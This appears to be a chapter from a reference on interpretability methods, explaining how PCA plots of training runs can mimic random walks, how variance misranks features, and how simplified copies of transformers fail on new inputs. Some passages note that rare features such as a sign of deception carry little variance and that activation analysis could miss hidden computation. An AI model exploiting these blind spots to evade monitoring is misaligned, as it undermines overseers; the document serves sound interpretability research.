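PCA plots avoid some of the problems of t-SNE and UMAP maps. Each axis is a weighted sum of the original measurements, and running PCA twice on the same data gives the same picture. Researchers therefore often use PCA to study how a network changes during training, or what it represents afterwards. Some also build a simplified copy of a network that keeps only the top few components, hoping that an explanation of the copy's behaviour will also apply to the original. But a PCA plot can show a smooth curve even when the underlying movement is random, and a copy that matches the original on familiar inputs can fail to match it on new ones.

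### Smooth curves from random movement

To plot a training run, researchers save all the network's parameters at regular intervals, treat each saved set as a point, and run PCA on the points. Lorch proposed this method in 2016, and Li and colleagues noted in 2018 that the first two components account for most of the variance. This does not by itself show that training follows a simple route through a few dimensions.

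Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what the same method produces when nothing guides the path. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step that is zero on average. They proved that for a long walk, in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, component k explains this share of the variance:

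share = 6/(π²k²)

In a principal component analysis of a high-dimensional random walk, the first component explains about 61 percent of the variance, the second 15 percent and the third 7 percent. Twelve components together explain about 95 percent, even though a walk of 1,000 steps spreads over 1,000 dimensions.

Random steps in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, a walk with steps of length 1 ends up about 10 units from its start after 100 steps and 20 units after 400, whichever directions it took. The distance between any two points therefore depends almost entirely on the number of steps between them. All such walks have nearly the same shape, so they produce nearly the same PCA plot.

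The plot is also very regular. After t steps of an n-step walk, the position along component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n). The position along the first component moves from one extreme to the other, while the position along the second goes to the opposite extreme and returns. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Other pairs give other Lissajous curves, the looping figures traced by two waves of different frequencies. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a 1,000-step walk in 10,000 dimensions and got curves that closely matched the formula.

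They then looked at two real training runs. The first trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and the second trained ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million parameters, on the much larger ImageNet collection. In the middle of training, ResNet-50's plots strongly resembled those of a random walk. Its variances generally followed the random-walk pattern too, but the first component held more than its expected share, particularly at the end of training, which the researchers describe as a random walk with a large drift. The linear classifier fit the random-walk pattern less well. By the middle of its training, variance was spread more evenly over the components after the first, as happens when something keeps pulling a random walk back toward a fixed point.

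ResNet-50 had learned something, since it classified 71 percent of the test images correctly. Learning can appear as a drift that is small compared with the random part of each step. Suppose every step combines random movement of length 1 with a drift of 0.05 in a constant direction. After 1,500 steps, the random movement has carried the network about 39 units and the drift has carried it 75. The drift then contributes nearly twice as much variance as the random movement. The extra variance in the first component is the evidence of a consistent direction, and the smooth curve adds no further evidence.

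PCA may emphasise the directions that matter least to training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein considered a random walk that is pulled toward a minimum of the loss, strongly in some directions and weakly in others. Movement in the strongly pulled directions soon levels off, while movement in the weakly pulled ones keeps growing. Eventually a few weakly pulled directions dominate the plot. The pull in these directions is weak because moving along them hardly changes the loss.

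### Choosing the right comparison

A null comparison helps only if the random data resemble the real data in the relevant way. For 1,000 independent random points in 10,000 dimensions, the first principal component explains only about 0.2 percent of the variance. A training run whose first component explains 61 percent looks extraordinary compared with those points, but that share is ordinary for a random walk. The random walk is the fairer comparison because, as in a random walk, each saved version of a network starts from the one before.

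Analysts may also be able to use the formula to check an apparent turning point, by plotting a different range of steps. In a random walk, the parabola turns halfway through the plotted steps. If the analyst plots all 10,000 steps of a run, the turn comes at step 5,000, but if they plot only the first 6,000, it comes at step 3,000. A turn that reflects a real change in the network should stay at about the same step.

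A network may have learned in stages even if its plot looks like a random walk, because a summary of the whole run can conceal them. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which urges researchers to study how training produces a model's behaviour, cites an example from Kangaslahti and colleagues. They found that a smooth overall loss curve hid sudden improvements in particular skills, which appeared only when they calculated the loss separately for different kinds of example.

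### Phantom oscillations

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with recordings of brain activity. In 2023 Shinn described "phantom oscillations", waves that appear in the principal components although nothing in the data oscillates. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that these waves arise when signals change smoothly over time or space, or when the same brief signal occurs at slightly different times. Most of the variance in a smooth signal comes from slow changes, which a few slow waves can describe efficiently.

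Researchers have known since the early 1990s that PCA on photographs also produces wave patterns. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, finds a related link between principal components and waves in physical systems that follow the same rules at every point of a grid. Because many kinds of data produce waves, a wave in the components is weak evidence of which process produced the data.

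*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through a simple case. Every neuron in a group responds with the same bell-shaped rise and fall, z(t), but researchers record the neurons in different sessions, so each response is shifted by a small time τ. For small shifts,

z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τz′(t)

where z′ is the rate of change of z. A bell-shaped curve has a positive rate of change on the way up and a negative one on the way down, so z′ looks like one cycle of a wave. PCA can return z as one component and something close to z′ as the next. The data contain a single signal with imperfect timing, but an analyst might report two signals, one of them oscillating.

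The same could happen with conversations. Suppose a model's projection onto a persona vector rises and falls once in each of 50 conversations, a turn or two earlier in some than in others. PCA on the 50 records could produce a wave-shaped component, and a researcher might conclude that the model swings between two states. If the wave came from the differences in timing, it would shrink or disappear when the researcher aligned the conversations by their peaks and repeated the PCA.

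Dyer and Kording also show that a round cloud of points, a set of several clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur can all have the same principal components, so PCA can't distinguish them. More flexible methods can find structure that PCA misses, but they can also produce false structure. For example, jPCA looks for rotating patterns of brain activity and can find them where there are none.

### Why large variance isn't importance

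Even when a component reflects something real, its share of the variance may be a poor measure of its importance. The two-question network from the start of this reference answered both questions perfectly but represented the hard answer much more weakly than the easy one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* reports the original experiments and shows where this difference came from and how it affected later analyses.

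The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard answer was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The network learned the easy answer almost at once, but that answer's share of the variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was improving fastest on the hard one. To someone watching only the top components, the network would have seemed to concentrate on the easy question just as it was learning the hard one.

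The researchers then steered the network along each answer's direction. This reversed the network's answers to one question without changing its answers to the other, unless the push was extremely large. Reversing the hard answer took a smaller push than reversing the easy one. So the low-variance direction mattered just as much to the output, and the output was more sensitive to it.

The researchers also tested what a simplified copy of the network would lose. A copy with only the top two components still answered the easy question perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than guessing on the hard one. Removing the top components instead hurt the easy answers more than the hard ones. When the researchers trained networks on more easy questions, the hard answer moved into later components, so no fixed number of components is safe for every network.

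Learning order explains only part of the gap. A network can also compute a nonlinear rule in several ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". Each version leaves different intermediate results in the activations, which spreads the variance over more directions. When the researchers trained the hard question first and counted every pattern of inputs relevant to it, the gap vanished. Much of the seemingly missing variance had been in a form that the simpler analysis didn't measure.

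Common features also took up more variance than rare ones when the researchers trained networks on equally difficult features, some present in 50 percent of the data and others in only 10 percent. Some of this gap is arithmetic, because a feature that divides the data less evenly contributes less variance, as with the fantastical roles in the Assistant Axis example. A feature present in one input in a thousand, such as a sign that the model is deceiving its user, contributes 250 times less variance than one present in half of the inputs, even if the network represents both equally strongly when they occur.

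The bias doesn't always favour simple features. ResNets trained to name the colour, texture and shape of an object represented shape most strongly, although colour was the easiest to learn. After long training with Adam (a common training algorithm) and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), some simple networks represented the harder feature slightly more strongly than the easier one. An analyst therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that complicated features are always weakly represented.

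### What interventions leave out

In their 2025 review of these results, Lampinen and colleagues consider several remedies and doubt that any of them is enough alone. Giving every direction equal weight would remove the bias toward high variance, but it would also fill the analysis with directions that don't affect the network's behaviour. The two-question network, for example, makes two yes-or-no decisions from its last layer of activations, so at most two directions in that layer can affect its output. Sparse autoencoders may also be biased toward high-variance features, because they are trained to reconstruct activations with little squared error.

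Interventions are better evidence, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on with PCA, regression or clustering, so they are unlikely to test a direction that those tools missed. A strong intervention can also mask other contributions, making one of several mechanisms look like the only one. For example, steering can confirm that a direction affects honesty without ruling out other mechanisms that affect when the model lies.

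Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of what the system does. Anyone who knows that the small network produces two outputs will notice that the top components account for only one of them, and can look for the other. This is good advice for such a small network, but nobody has a complete list of what a large language model can do, and the missing capabilities may be the ones that matter for safety.

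In the worst case, the activations could be almost unreadable. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. A system that worked this way could use information at every step without any ordinary analysis finding it. Such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, which is some reason to expect trained networks to use simpler formats. But the example shows that failing to find a feature with PCA is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

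Still, they don't regard analysing activations as useless. The easy feature that PCA found really did control half of the network's behaviour.

### Simplified copies that fail on new data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, simplified one part of each, and checked whether the simplified copy made the same predictions as the original.

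The first task was to complete strings of balanced brackets, such as {[]()}. The model had to predict which of 20 types each closing bracket was, when it came at least ten positions after its opening bracket. The depth of a bracket is the number of brackets open at that point. The 200,000 training strings went up to a depth of 10.

The transformers had two layers, and the researchers simplified the attention in the second. Attention determines which earlier positions the model draws information from. Each position has a "query" vector and each earlier position a "key" vector, and the model attends most to positions whose keys best match the query. In these models, both vectors had 32 entries. The researchers tried three simplifications:

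- Singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA, finds the directions along which the keys and queries are largest. The copy keeps the first few and drops the others.
- Clustering sorts the vectors into groups, and the copy replaces each vector with the centre of its group.
- "One-hot" attention puts all the attention on the single best-matching position.

SVD and clustering need sample data, for which the researchers used 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention doesn't depend on any data.

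| Test strings | Original model | SVD and clustering copies | One-hot copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bracket patterns | Perfect | Close match | Close match |
| New bracket patterns | Nearly perfect | Poorer match, more mistakes | Close match |
| Deeper than in training | About 75 percent correct | Poorer match, more mistakes | Slightly better than the original |

With SVD, the researchers could cut the 32 dimensions to four and still get the same prediction nearly 100 percent of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the four-dimensional copy often went wrong where the original was right, so an analyst who studied the copy would have underestimated the original. The one-hot copy matched the original everywhere except on deeper strings, where it did slightly better, so it would have led the analyst to overestimate the original on those strings.

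Both errors matter for safety work. Evaluators may approve a model that needs stronger safeguards if they underestimate how well a dangerous skill carries over to new situations. If they overestimate how well the model follows a safety rule in new situations, they may rely on the rule in cases where the model breaks it.

### Why agreement on familiar data was misleading

A plot of the bracket model's top components suggested that the first layer calculates the depth at each position and the second finds the most recent unmatched bracket at the same depth. This picture looked convincing and resembled an algorithm that people had already written for transformers. It was probably right in outline, but the simplified copy of the model had lost the detail that the original needed for harder strings.

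One prominent component in the plot separated odd depths from even ones. In a string that goes no deeper than 2, the only odd depth is 1 and the only even depth is 2, so this component alone identifies the depth. In a string that goes down to 10, five depths are odd and five are even, so the component only narrows the depth to five possibilities. Consistent with this, when the SVD copy attended to the wrong position, it was generally an even number of places from the right one, and so had the same parity of depth. On strings deeper than any in training, a copy with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

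The familiar test was also easier because its strings were short. Long bracket patterns almost never repeat, so the strings with patterns from the training set had at most 30 brackets. Friedman and colleagues also tested fresh strings drawn in the same way as the training strings. Almost all had new patterns, and the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with new patterns. The copies therefore did worse on ordinary unseen strings as well as on deliberately unusual ones. Length and complexity may explain much of the gap that the researchers attribute to novelty.

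An average can hide a failure like this. Suppose one request in a hundred is unusual, and a copy matches the original on every ordinary request but on only half of the unusual ones. The overall agreement is 99.5 percent. Adding another million ordinary requests to the test would not reveal the problem.

### Code and other tasks

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger transformers that predicted the next character in computer code. These had four layers, each with four attention heads, which are attention calculations that run side by side. The researchers trained the models on functions in the programming language Java, then simplified one head at a time with SVD. For characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified copies matched its predictions more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had not seen in training. The difference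 was statistically significant at every level of simplification, though it came from only three training runs.

The gap was small for spaces and common keywords, which are often predictable from the surrounding text, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention head from 64 dimensions to 16 reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in the other languages. This head appeared to be part of an "induction head", a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Copying the right name requires a precise match, which the dropped dimensions seem to have helped with, especially in unfamiliar code.

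Some new data caused no gap. The copies did as well as the originals on Java functions with deeper brackets than any in training, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. On SCAN, a task of translating instructions such as "turn thrice" into lists of commands, there was no gap when a familiar type of instruction used a new verb, but there was a small, consistent gap when the instructions were longer. Knowing that data is new is therefore not enough to predict whether a copy will fail. The gaps were largest where the original relied on a fine distinction that easier cases didn't require.

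Friedman and colleagues offer two possible causes. They fitted the simplifications to training data, which may have lacked directions that matter only at greater depths. In that case, refitting with deeper strings might help. Or the important features might be present in the sample but faint, as in the two-question network, and SVD would drop them whatever data it used. Researchers could separate these causes by refitting the copy on deeper strings and testing it on a fresh set. If the gap remained with the same number of dimensions, faint features would be the more likely explanation.

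All of these models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit, a group of components that work together, could produce larger failures. They also note that their findings may matter to companies that compress language models to run them more cheaply. Earlier work by Hooker and colleagues found that removing parameters from image networks hurt performance most on a particular subset of images, which people also tended to find hard. The results of safety tests on a full model may therefore not hold for a compressed version, especially on rare inputs.

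### Comparing a network with its untrained self

A network with random parameters is another useful null comparison. In the two-question experiment, researchers could read the easy answer from an untrained network's last layer of activations with at least 98 percent accuracy. Finding that answer in a trained network therefore doesn't show that training put it there. Biderman and colleagues recommend this comparison and cite a 2025 result by Heap and colleagues, who got plausible-looking interpretations from sparse autoencoders applied to untrained networks. Such interpretations may reflect patterns in the input text or the expectations of the people reading them.

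A trained network may well use information that was already available before training, as the two-question network did with the easy answer. So if a structure appears in both the trained and untrained networks, the analyst still needs an intervention to find out whether the trained one uses it.

Biderman and colleagues would go further and study many networks throughout their training. In one study they describe, language models suddenly developed internal representations of grammar shortly before they became much better at grammatical tasks. The researchers then changed when these representations developed and confirmed that the representations led to the improvement. Another study trained hundreds of small models and found that particular attention patterns correlated with particular behaviour on new data. Experiments like these can link an internal structure to behaviour much more firmly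 than a plot of one finished model can, but nobody can afford to train a frontier model hundreds of times.

Studying training may also show where PCA does describe something real. Biderman and colleagues point to OpenFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its predictions early in training were approximately the best possible flattened versions of its final predictions, as if the network learned one spatial dimension after another. Biderman and colleagues consider this an open problem because it isn't clear which theory of learning, if any, would have predicted it.

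### Testing a copy on shifted data

Biderman and colleagues argue that an interpretation should predict what a model will do on data where the supposed mechanism still works but easier shortcuts don't. For the bracket model, an analyst could write strings in which several unmatched brackets have the same parity of depth, so that parity alone can't distinguish them. The analyst should record the copy's predictions before running the original, because it is otherwise too easy to adjust the explanation to fit the results.

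To check whether the discarded components matter, the analyst runs the network with only the top k components of some layer, records its behaviour, and adds the others back a few at a time. If the behaviour changes, the summary left out something the network uses. In the two-question network, this would reveal the hard answer around the fourth component, while a plot of the variance would give little reason to look beyond the second.

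The test has to include unusual inputs as well as familiar ones, because restoring dimensions to the four-dimensional bracket copy would have changed almost nothing on familiar patterns. It also needs a control, because deleting components, like patching, can push a network into states it never normally reaches, and this may cause some of the damage. Removing random directions that carry the same variance gives a rough idea of how much. If the network still works after that but fails without the discarded components, the analyst has good evidence that those components held something the network needed.
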